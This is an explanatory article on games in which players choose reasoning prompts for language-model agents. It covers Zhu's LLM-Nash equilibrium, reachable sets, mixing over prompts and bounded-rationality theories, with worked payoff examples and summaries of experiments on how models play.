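# Games in which language-model agents choose reasoning prompts

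## What does it mean to choose a prompt instead of an action?

A game over prompts is a game-theoretic model of people, organisations or programs that act through language models. Each player chooses a reasoning prompt, a text that tells a language model how to think about a decision. The language model then chooses the move, and the player receives the payoff. In classical game theory, the player chooses the move directly, or the probability of making each move. The best-known game over prompts is the LLM-Nash game, where LLM stands for large language model. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) introduced it for applications in automated negotiation, voting and computer security.

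### Games and equilibria

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff function for each, which attaches a number to every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide whether to cooperate or defect, neither seeing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs is this, with the row player's number first:

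| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any alternative would, given what the other players do. In this game, defecting is the best response to both cooperation (it earns 5 points instead of 3) and defection (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players would earn more if they both cooperated (3 points each instead of 1).

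Matching pennies has no equilibrium of that simple kind. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match, and the second wins a point from the first if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Whatever the coins show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so an equilibrium requires mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players who mix compare expected payoffs, the payoff of each outcome weighted by its probability. If the second player shows heads with probability *q*, the first player's expected payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Unless *q* is one half, one side has a higher expected payoff and the first player can exploit the bias. The same holds with the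 roles reversed, so in the only equilibrium both players show each side half the time.

Rock-paper-scissors extends this to three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. In equilibrium each player uses each move a third of the time. That mixture is safe because it averages 0 against any opponent, but it therefore gains nothing from a weak one. Suppose the opponent plays rock 20% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 50%. Rock then earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per game on average, scissors earns 0.1 and paper loses 0.3, so the best response is to play rock every time.

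John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix, meaning that each player can choose any probability distribution over its actions and sample from it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown ask whether people really sample from distributions in their heads, and they list other readings of a mixed strategy, such as the opponents' uncertainty about what a player will do. For a language model, the natural reading is the literal one, in which the player samples its action from a distribution.

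### How a text becomes a move

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A prompt is the text a user supplies at the start. It changes only what the model conditions on, not the model's weights, which are numbers fixed in training.

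When such a model plays rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure yields a probability for each move. If the model must answer in one word, these are the probabilities of the three words. If it writes out some reasoning first, the probability of rock is the total probability of all replies that end in rock. The probabilities with which a given model takes each action, under a given prompt and given information, are called the induced action distribution. This distribution has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy, but the player chooses it only indirectly, by choosing a prompt.

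The model's output also depends on temperature, a setting outside the prompt. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes how temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution over possible next words. As temperature falls towards zero, the program ends up choosing the most likely word every time, so the model cannot randomise even when prompted to.

An experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, shows most clearly how much difference a prompt can make. They had two copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma in the table above for 50 rounds. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own cumulative payoff, described the game and listed the earlier rounds. Only the last line varied. One version asked for an answer of "exactly one word", and another told the model to "Think step by step" before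 giving its one-word answer.

With the one-word instruction, both copies of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated in every round of all ten runs. With the step-by-step instruction, they almost always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far the observed frequencies of play are from the nearest Nash equilibrium, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 in this game. The distance averaged 2.00 with the one-word instruction and 0.00 with the step-by-step instruction. Each side earns 150 points from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation and 50 points from 50 rounds of mutual defection, so each scored about 100 points less with the instruction that brought play into line with equilibrium theory.

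The description of the game named mutual defection as the equilibrium, so a model that reasons at length may just be following that hint, although removing it changed none of the results that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos checked. Both copies also received the same last line, so the comparison does not directly measure what one player would gain by switching instructions while the other kept its own. That gain determines whether a pair of prompts is an equilibrium. The effect depends on the model as well as the prompt, since the smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected under either instruction.

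The effect runs in the same direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o as in Llama. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game, where each of four members either keeps a sum of money or pays it into a pot that the organiser doubles and divides equally. Each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the giver, so a member earns more by keeping the money. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it worked through fifteen reasoning steps.

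These models date from 2024, but newer ones still behave differently when given the same text. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) compares 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperate to the end, some defect only in the last round, and some defect from the start.

 

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, which responded to the same prompt in three different ways. So a player has to choose a prompt for a particular model.

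### Bounded rationality

Economists' perfectly rational agent knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can solve whatever optimisation problem identifies the best one. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed replacing it with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity of real organisms. He coined the term bounded rationality for this proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. The term now covers a wide family of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

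A language-model agent is a candidate because it often misses the best response even in games small enough to solve on paper. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in experiments that other researchers had designed for people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the next move depended detectably on the result of the last round in 63 of 126 model runs, compared with 36 of 90 human players. The models also played two simple bots with fixed rules. They beat one by a wider margin than people did. Against the other, people finished about six wins ahead on average and the models about six behind.

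More recently, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested how models randomise in matching pennies with unequal prizes. Without a tool for generating random choices, the models played nearly pure strategies, and their choices depended on their own prizes and the order in which the options appeared. In equilibrium, a player's odds depend on the opponent's prizes, because the player must leave the opponent nothing to exploit. With the tool, the models closely followed odds they were given but did not reliably find the right odds themselves.

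"Bounded" may not be the right word for all of this. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trace the larger models' steady cooperation to the words "cooperate" and "defect", and it disappears under neutral labels. That looks more like a habit picked up from text than a shortage of computing capacity. But the models did not reliably play strategically under neutral labels either. Across 48 randomly generated games, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42%, and Llama-3-70B did so in none.

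### The two layers of a single play

Zhu's model separates the player from the agent, which classical theory treats as one. The player, on the upper layer, selects the prompt and receives the payoff, while the agent, on the lower layer, is the language model that acts for the player. In a single play, each player first receives some information, such as a record of the opponent's past moves, and then picks a reasoning prompt based on it, without knowing the opponent's pick. Each model reads its player's information and prompt and produces a distribution over actions, from which one action is drawn. The two actions determine the payoffs.

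The opponent from earlier plays rock, paper and scissors 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Two of Zhu's sample prompts are "Exploit opponent's bias. Respond to their most frequent move" and "Assume uniform play. Choose uniformly." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first leads the model to play rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, and that the second leads it to play all three equally often. The first prompt earns an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 per game, and the second earns 0. A player with only these two prompts does best with the first, but would earn 0.2 by playing rock every time.

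The shortfall in this example comes from the reachable set, not from a mistake by the player. The reachable set is the collection of action distributions that the available prompts can draw out of the model. Zhu therefore writes that rationality is "relocated from the action level to the reasoning level", and treats the limits of the prompts and the model as the source of bounded rationality. Zhu calls the combination of a player's information, available prompts and model a mindset.

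### Where the idea came from

Most early work combining game theory and language models had other aims. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a literature that largely uses games to test how well models play, uses game theory to improve their training, or models their effects on markets and society. In the tests, the experimenter chooses the prompt and observes what the model does.

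In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), Gemp, Patel and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated a conversation between two language models as a game in which the actions were instructions from a finite list. In a fruit-trading negotiation, the instruction could set an "assertive" or "submissive" tone, and in a debate it could call for an appeal to logic, character or emotion. They used standard equilibrium-finding software to choose among the instructions, aiming to make the models negotiate and argue better.

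Zhu named the idea and gave it a general definition in July 2025, then developed it into a theory of players whose reasoning is limited. In Zhu's basic game, both players move once, at the same time, whereas Gemp and colleagues modelled exchanges of several messages. The equilibrium is a pair of prompts where neither player would gain by changing only their own. A companion text on cybersecurity from the same month, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), applies the definition to an attacker and a defender.

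Having players choose prompts instead of actions reopens questions that classical theory had settled. Nash's theorem covers players who can produce any mixture of actions, so it is not immediately clear when an equilibrium over prompts exists. It is also unclear how much choosing a prompt differs from choosing an action if the available prompts include direct orders such as "play rock". A player who picks the best available prompt may or may not count as a utility maximiser, and having more prompts to choose from may help a player or provoke a damaging reply. Someone who delegates to a model might even do better by giving it goals other than their own. The answers could depend on the order of moves and on what each side can guess about how the other reasons. Two practical questions are how to search a nearly endless set of possible prompts and whether real models respond to a prompt consistently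 enough for its payoff to be a definite number.

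## How is a game over prompts defined, and when does it have an equilibrium?

Zhu's definition starts with an ordinary game between two players, A and D, who move at the same time. In the security examples, A is an attacker and D is a defender. Zhu then gives each player some information, a set of prompts and a language model. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) instead has one player move first.

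### The parts of the definition

Each player's information is what that player has observed before the game. For instance, an attacker may have watched network traffic, and the defender may have read system logs. A chooses a prompt *x* from a set *X*, and D chooses a prompt *y* from a set *Y*. The two players may use different models, so θ denotes the parameters of A's model and δ those of D's. Zhu calls these parameters a player's "worldview" because they hold what the model learned in training.

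A function takes A's information, the prompt *x* and the parameters θ, and returns the induced action distribution. D has a function of the same kind. Zhu treats both functions as fixed once the players have their models, so a player can change only what goes into the model. Temperature and any hidden instructions from the model's provider also affect the output, so θ must include them along with the model's weights. If they changed from one play to the next, the same prompt would no longer be the same strategy.

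Zhu defines a mindset inconsistently. The 2025 paper first defines it as the combination of all the information a player might receive, the whole prompt set and the model. Its definition of equilibrium instead uses the word for one piece of information, one prompt and the model. The cybersecurity chapter, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, combines one piece of information with the whole prompt set. The chapter's version fits the equilibrium conditions best, because those conditions compare all of a player's prompts while the information stays the same.

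Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be A's expected payoff when the players use prompts *x* and *y*, and let *W*(*x*, *y*) be D's. The probability of each pair of actions is the product of the two models' probabilities, which assumes that the models draw their actions independently. A pair of prompts (*x*, *y*) is a reasoning equilibrium if two inequalities hold:

*V*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *V*(*x*′, *y*) for every prompt *x*′ in *X*

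*W*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *W*(*x*, *y*′) for every prompt *y*′ in *Y*

Both comparisons cover only the prompts on the player's own list, run on the player's own model. The pair is therefore still an equilibrium even if an unlisted prompt would earn A more.

### Choosing a prompt from information

The best prompt usually depends on what the player has seen, so Zhu adds a higher-level policy, a rule that assigns a prompt to each piece of information. In matching pennies, a player might use one prompt after seeing the opponent favour heads and another after seeing no pattern. According to the cybersecurity chapter, a designer can write such a rule by hand, optimise it, or have it draw the prompt at random from a distribution that depends on the information.

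The two inequalities in Zhu's definition hold both players' information fixed, but A will often not know what D has seen, and so cannot tell which prompt D's policy will select. Game theorists usually handle this with a Bayesian game, assigning a probability to every combination of the players' information and looking for an equilibrium between policies. A finite game stays finite under this approach. For example, a player with two prompts and three possible observations has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Zhu's definition includes no such probabilities, so as it stands it suits cases where each player knows what the other has observed.

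The cybersecurity chapter also sorts prompts into four types:

- chain-of-thought prompts, which call for reasoning in several steps;
- framing prompts, which set a tone or a strategic stance;
- theory-of-mind prompts, which direct the model to consider what others believe and intend;
- memory prompts, which carry context from one turn to the next.

A prompt can combine one part of each of the four types. In the chapter's phishing example, the recipient's prompt begins "Interpret this message in light of known phishing tactics", which directs the model to consider the sender's intentions. A designer can use the classification to build a prompt set. For example, five wordings of each part would make 5⁴ = 625 prompts. However, the equilibrium conditions do not depend on the classification. A model also reads the four parts as one text, so changing the tone may also change the reasoning.

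### With finitely many prompts, the game is a table

If both prompt sets are finite, the game reduces to a payoff table over prompts. Let each row of a matrix *P* hold the action distribution that one of A's prompts induces, and let the rows of *Q* do the same for D. Let *U* be A's payoff matrix in the underlying game. A's table over prompts is then

*P U Q*ᵀ

where *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with its rows and columns swapped. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is A's expected payoff when A uses prompt *i* and D uses prompt *j*. Putting D's payoff matrix in place of *U* gives D's table. The wording of the prompts has dropped out, and two prompts that induce the same distribution count as the same strategy, however differently they read.

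Take matching pennies, with A as the player who wins when the coins match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has one prompt under which its model shows heads 80% of the time and another under which it shows heads 30% of the time. Call them A80 and A30. D's two prompts, D70 and D20, lead to heads 70% and 20% of the time. With A80 against D70, the coins match with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so A's expected payoff is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The full table of A's payoffs, with D's being the same numbers with the sign reversed, is:

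| | D70 | D20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A80 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| A30 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

No pair of prompts here satisfies both inequalities. At A80 and D70, D gains by switching to D20. A then gains by switching to A30, D gains by returning to D70, and A gains by returning to A80, which restarts the cycle.

Zhu acknowledges that an equilibrium in single prompts may not exist, so Theorem 1 allows each player to choose its prompt at random, with any probabilities. At least one equilibrium then exists if *X* and *Y* are finite. Zhu gives no proof, but the theorem follows directly from Nash's 1951 theorem because the table over prompts is an ordinary finite game.

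*Universal Decision Learners* (2026) describes a Nash equilibrium as the overlap between the players' best-response conditions, and notes that this description does not guarantee any overlap. Letting players mix between prompts guarantees one. If two prompts are equally good responses, every mixture of them is equally good too, so the set of best responses has no holes. That set also changes without leaving gaps as the opponent's mixture changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then ensures that some pair of mixtures are best responses to each other. Without mixing, A's best response jumps from A80 to A30, and the players can keep switching prompts in response to each other forever.

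In the example, suppose A uses A80 with probability *s*. A's expected payoff is 0.24*s* − 0.16(1 − *s*) against D70 and −0.36*s* + 0.24(1 − *s*) against D20. If these payoffs differ, D can pick the prompt that leaves A with less. They are equal when *s* = 0.4. The same calculation for D gives D70 a probability of 0.6. A's model then shows heads with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and D's with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both players average 0, as in the classical equilibrium, although none of the four prompts alone makes a model show heads half the time.

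The player mixes between prompts outside the model, for example by picking one with a random number generator, so mixing works even if the model cannot randomise. At a temperature of zero, a player with one prompt that always leads to heads and another that always leads to tails can still play heads with any probability.

Theorem 1 guarantees an equilibrium whatever the numbers in *P* and *Q*, so the existence of an equilibrium is little evidence of how well the agents reason. Even a model that consistently misread every prompt would produce a table with an equilibrium.

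### The reachable set and what mixing adds to it

In the example, A's reachable set (the action distributions its prompts can produce) has two members, heads with probability 0.8 and heads with probability 0.3. Mixing extends this set to its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members, so A can reach every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.8. In a game with three actions, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and the hull of three prompts is a smaller triangle with those prompts' distributions at its corners.

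Expected payoffs are averages, so a mixture of prompts has the same expected payoff as its average action distribution. A game over prompts with mixing is therefore the underlying game with each player restricted to the convex hull of the action distributions their prompts produce. If both players' classical equilibrium distributions lie inside their hulls, the classical equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game over prompts, because any gain from switching prompts would also be a gain from switching actions in the underlying game.

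This also determines which new prompts can matter. A prompt that made A's model show heads half the time would add nothing for a player who can already mix A80 and A30. But if A had a prompt with 60% heads in place of A30, the hull would run from 0.6 to 0.8 and exclude a fair coin (0.5). D would then do best with D20 whatever A did, and A's best option would be the 60% prompt, with an average loss of 0.12 per game.

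Mixing over prompts is already used in practice outside games. *General Social Agents* (2025) starts from a finite list of prompts, records the distribution of answers that a model predicts under each, and finds the weights that bring the combined distribution closest to a set of training data. The weights are chosen to fit data rather than to earn a payoff, but they can produce the same convex hull of distributions as mixing over the same prompts in a game.

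The term "reachable set" comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applied it to the set of outputs that prompts can produce from a language model. For more than 97% of the Wikipedia passages tested, some prompt of at most ten tokens made the model output the correct next token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. These results suggest a very large reachable set, but the experiment tested only single output tokens and accepted any string as a prompt, so a player who writes meaningful instructions may reach far fewer outputs.

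*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many samples it takes to map a reachable set without knowing anything about the model's internals. The method is to divide a measurable property of the output, such as its formality, into bins, try random prompts, and record which bins the outputs fall into. With ten bins, the formula gives 104 samples for 95% confidence of finding every bin that a random prompt hits at least 5% of the time. A player in a game needs to find the most profitable prompt, which may be one in a million, and so small a sample would almost certainly miss it. The player also needs to know the probabilities of actions, which take many runs of each prompt to estimate.

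### When the prompt set is infinite

Every real prompt set is finite because a model has a finite vocabulary and a limited input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens. Theorem 1 covers a game over all of them, though the payoff table would be too large to write out. Infinite sets arise when a theorist drops the length limit or lets part of a prompt vary continuously. *General Social Agents* describes templates of the second kind, which have numerical settings for an agent's traits.

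Nash's theorem does not cover infinite games, which may have no equilibrium. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012) recounts two classic results from 1952. Irving Glicksberg showed that a mixed equilibrium exists if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous. Loosely, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains every limit that its strategies approach, and payoffs are continuous if a small change of strategy changes them only slightly. Gérard Debreu obtained an equilibrium by also requiring convex strategy sets and quasi-concave payoffs, which roughly means that a player's payoff has a single peak as its own strategy varies. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) extends Glicksberg's result from finitely many players to infinitely many.

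Text fits these conditions poorly. The cybersecurity chapter proposes measuring the distance between prompts and requires nearby prompts to induce similar distributions. It also warns of "prompt instability", where a small change in wording greatly alters behaviour. Payoffs then jump between neighbouring prompts, and Glicksberg's theorem does not apply. Treating every two different prompts as far apart would make any payoff function continuous, but an infinite set of prompts would no longer be compact.

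Existence proofs for language-model agents tend to avoid the problem by defining strategies as something other than prompts. In *DUEL* (2026), two models play a zero-sum game whose strategies are the models' parameters. Small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the output probabilities, so continuity is plausible, and the proof assumes that the parameters lie in a compact set. *DICE* (2026) lets each agent adopt any distribution over actions in every situation it might face. This makes the strategy set compact, but it also removes the limit on behaviour that distinguishes a game over prompts from a classical one.

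It is better to measure the closeness of prompts by the behaviour they produce. If the underlying game has finitely many actions, payoffs always vary continuously with the action distributions, however erratically those depend on the wording. An equilibrium can then fail to exist only if the prompts' action distributions approach some distribution without ever reaching it. Imagine a prisoner's dilemma with an endless list of prompts, where prompt number *n* makes the model defect with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so a higher-numbered prompt is always better, no prompt or mixture of prompts is a best response, and there is no equilibrium. But with the payoffs used earlier, where defecting earns at most 2 points more than cooperating, a player at prompt 100 could gain at most 0.02 by moving further down the list. Similarly, in any finite underlying game, the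 players can always choose mixtures over finitely many prompts such that none of them could gain more than a tiny amount, set as small as one likes, by switching, so an infinite prompt set is not a serious obstacle in practice.

### How later work changes the definition

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), the player chooses a model (θ in Zhu's notation) rather than a prompt. The strategies are the models in a finite portfolio, and the player may mix over them. The experiments support treating this as a strategic choice. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Averaged over all opponents, the 3-billion version scored 87.5 out of 100 and the 8-billion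 version 69.6.

Mammadli and colleagues also charge the player for the tokens its model uses, so the payoff no longer depends on actions alone. Two models that behave identically but differ in price are different strategies, and each row of *P U Q*ᵀ needs an extra cost term. An equilibrium still exists in the single-round game because the table is still finite, but the convex hull of action distributions no longer describes everything that affects a player's payoff.

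Zhu's assumption that the model responds to prompts in a fixed way is also questionable. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) models a user whose prompt passes through an interpreter, which may rewrite it before the language model responds. The system has its own objective, and changing that objective changes how the interpreter rewrites prompts. This makes the provider another player, and a prompt that was a best response may no longer be one after the system changes.

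Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, cite Zhu's work among approaches that keep equilibria computable by restricting players to small, task-specific strategy sets, and argue that such equilibria may be of limited use for predicting behaviour outside those sets. In their model, the players are agents running social media accounts. Each group of people in a population has a language model trained on its opinions, and a player's strategy is a set of weights on these models. The agent's output distribution is the weighted average of the models' distributions, so the strategy set is already a convex hull. A player's payoff rises when it appeals to large groups and falls when it contradicts itself or resembles other accounts. This payoff is concave in the player's own weights, which meets Debreu's conditions, so an equilibrium exists without randomising between strategies.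 Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this equilibrium when every group receives some weight.

Sometimes no account speaks for a group. Suppose there are two accounts and two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the audience. With only two groups, the penalty for self-contradiction is the same whatever the weights, so only audience size and similarity matter. If both accounts speak only for the majority, an account that switched entirely to the minority would lose 0.4 units of audience and avoid 1 unit of similarity. It will stay with the majority if the platform rewards a unit of audience more than 2.5 times as heavily as it penalises a unit of similarity. Both accounts then ignore the minority, which Wang and colleagues call political exclusion.

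*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers of AI advice as the players. Each provider instructs many clients, who play an underlying game against one another and follow their instructions exactly, so every action distribution is reachable. As expected from the convex hull argument, the equilibria are those of the underlying game as long as each provider advises clients in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers.

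The result changes when a provider advises both sides. Shaki and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each, two defectors get −4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 0 while the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider recommends cooperation because its clients mostly meet each other, and two cooperators lose 4 points in total while a mixed pair loses 5. The large provider's clients average −2.3, while the small provider's clients, who mostly meet cooperators, average −0.4. In a game where the majority's choice wins a prize, the larger provider's clients do better.

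## Do the players still maximise utility?

The player in Zhu's LLM-Nash game still maximises utility, although Zhu contrasts the game with "classical games that assume utility-maximizing agents with full rationality". The payoff function is fixed, as in classical theory, and the player picks the prompt with the highest expected payoff. The only restriction is that the player cannot choose an action distribution outside the reachable set, because no prompt produces one.

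Zhu's remark that rationality moves to the reasoning level supports this reading, because it means players "choose the best reasoning process available within their mindset".

Unlike a player in classical theory, a language-model agent continues a text, and it can do so without comparing the payoffs of different actions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that a model retrieves the solutions to famous games from the textbooks, papers and exam answers in its training data. It also argues that the model has to compute in unfamiliar games, where the amount of computation it may use limits how well it plays.

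Moving the maximisation from the agent to the player makes the player's problem harder. Against the biased rock-paper-scissors opponent from earlier, a player can find the best move with three subtractions. To find the best prompt, a player must also know how the model responds to every prompt on the list, and Zhu's definition assumes the player has that knowledge.

### Who chooses the prompt?

The definition leaves open who or what chooses the prompt. In the simplest case, it is a person with fixed goals, such as a seller who instructs a bargaining agent. This person should switch prompts whenever a better one becomes available or a change in payoffs makes another prompt better. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) also makes the human user the maximiser. The user exchanges messages with an AI consultant and then acts, receiving the payoff of the game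 minus a cost for the messages. The consultant has preferences about the conversation and the facts, but not about the result of the game. Because the user takes the final action, a poor consultant may leave the user badly informed, but every action remains available. In Zhu's game, the model takes the action, so its limits restrict what the player can do.

A software agent might instead pick its own prompt, by asking the model which item on a list to use. The model may then mistakenly choose a poor prompt when a better one is on the list. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) explains why the choice matters in repeated games. An agent that predicts the opponent's next move and responds to it will eventually play close to an equilibrium of the single round. That procedure generally cannot sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards,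 such as lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which require the agent to compare whole plans. An agent that selects its own way of reasoning therefore needs a further procedure to make that selection.

Perhaps nobody maximises, and companies instead copy prompts that have worked for others and drop the ones that have not. Popular prompts should do well in common situations, but they may do badly in rare ones and adapt slowly when payoffs change. In *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs*, Ho simulated this kind of selection with simple machines instead of prompts. The population began by defecting often and evolved towards cooperation. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size, but survived a penalty for switching often between internal states.

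*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) calls it an open empirical question whether language-model agents need new theoretical foundations or only modified classical ones. It proposes testing models with prompts such as "follow your instinct" and "choose optimally". Under Zhu's definition, a person choosing from a list of prompts is already a classical player with fewer strategies, so that case needs no experiment. The question is open for agents that choose their own prompts and for prompts that spread by copying.

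### The regress

If an agent picks its own prompt, the instruction "Choose the most profitable of these prompts" is itself a prompt, and another wording might work better. Choosing that wording takes another instruction, and so on without end. The problem predates language models. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of a choice between $100 and a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The better choice depends only on the number, but a person may be unable to work out whether it is prime. An economist could assume that the person chooses the best method of deciding, weighing the effort against the money. But someone who cannot find the best action may not be able to find the best method either.

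Lipman's answer starts with the available actions and the agent's uncertainty about them. He adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as running a calculation and acting on the result. The agent may be unsure how long these procedures take or whether they work, so he adds that uncertainty and the procedures for reducing it. The regress ends if repeating this step produces a set that already contains every procedure for investigating its own members.

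Repeating the step once for every whole number is not always enough, because an agent could run one calculation from each level in turn, and that combined procedure belongs to none of the levels. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite numbers, which come after all the whole numbers. He proves that the expansion eventually stops if there is a limit on how much of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in one calculation. Without a limit, every set of possibilities would define a new calculation, so the calculations would always outnumber the possibilities. Once the expansion stops, Lipman argues, the agent can only choose the option it perceives as best.

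This makes it consistent to call a limited agent's choice of procedure optimal, but it predicts little. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, even though they may be badly wrong, and his proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options. He also remarks that an agent that misses some implications of what it knows may react to how a problem is presented. Reordering the rows of a payoff table can therefore change its behaviour. This fits language models well, since the order of the options affected the models in *Do Language Models Mix?*.

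With real language models, the regress stops at the text that starts the process, whether that is the player's instruction or the software's default. This text is in effect one more prompt on the player's list. Suppose it leads the model to select the exploiting prompt from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example 70% of the time and the uniform prompt 30% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.056, less than the 0.08 from using the exploiting prompt directly. Delegating the choice can still raise the expected payoff if the agent has information the player lacks, such as the opponent's latest moves.

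### Other ways to stop it

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) model players who choose computer programs to play for them. The computation reduces a player's utility, but Halpern and Pass assume that finding the best program does not. They defend this assumption for players with enough experience to know how all the programs behave. For less experienced players, they suggest a model in which each player starts with a few programs it understands. One of these is "thinking", which can add new programs to the list or improve the player's estimates of the old ones. The player can then make a best response at every moment, even though the list is still growing. People who draft, test and revise a prompt work in much the same way.

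In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player receives a random odd number of about 30 digits and may declare it prime, declare it composite or decline to answer. The player gains 2 for a correct answer, loses 1,000 for a wrong one and gains 1 for declining. The player also loses 2 for testing the number, so the best program overall is to decline every time. But for any particular number, the best program prints the correct answer without testing anything. Zhu's equilibrium conditions hold the player's information fixed. If the list of prompts includes "Answer prime" and "Answer composite", the conditions therefore require the player to choose the correct one, which means the player must already have solved the problem that the model was supposed to solve. This difficulty goes away if the player has to commit to one prompt before seeing the number.

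In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) avoid the regress by treating the comparison of costs and benefits as a description of how people behave, not a calculation they perform. In one of their games, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20, and players who name the same number get 10 extra each. An unreflective player says 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, which is the best response to 20, and a second step leads to 18.

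Each step of reasoning takes effort and has a value, and the player continues until the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose every step is worth 5 and the first four take 2, 4, 7 and 1 units of effort. The player stops after two steps, even though the fourth would take little effort, because it cannot see beyond the next step. If higher stakes raise the value to 8, the player takes all four. It may still act on fewer steps than it has taken if it thinks the opponent has reasoned less. In Alaoui and Penta's experiment, people played as if they had reasoned further when the stakes were higher and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (2022), they later worked out the conditions under which a decision to stop thinking can be described as weighing effort against value.

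Rather than maximising utility, a satisficer, in Herbert Simon's sense, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets an aspiration level, the least the player will accept. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who wants at least 0.05 per game might try the uniform prompt, which earns 0, and then the exploiting prompt, which earns 0.08. The player stops there and never tries a prompt that tells the model to play rock, which would earn 0.2. The result depends on the aspiration level and the order of search, and two satisficers can settle on prompts that do not form a reasoning equilibrium.

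### Choosing a machine or a rule

The idea of players choosing something to play the game for them goes back at least to *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986). In that paper, players choose finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Players maximise their average payoff over the repeated game and, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with the fewest states.

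Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so it needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A one-state machine that always cooperates earns just as much against it, so a player will drop the defecting state. The opponent can then defect without punishment. Rubinstein shows that cooperation cannot be the outcome when each player's machine must remain an optimal choice at every stage.

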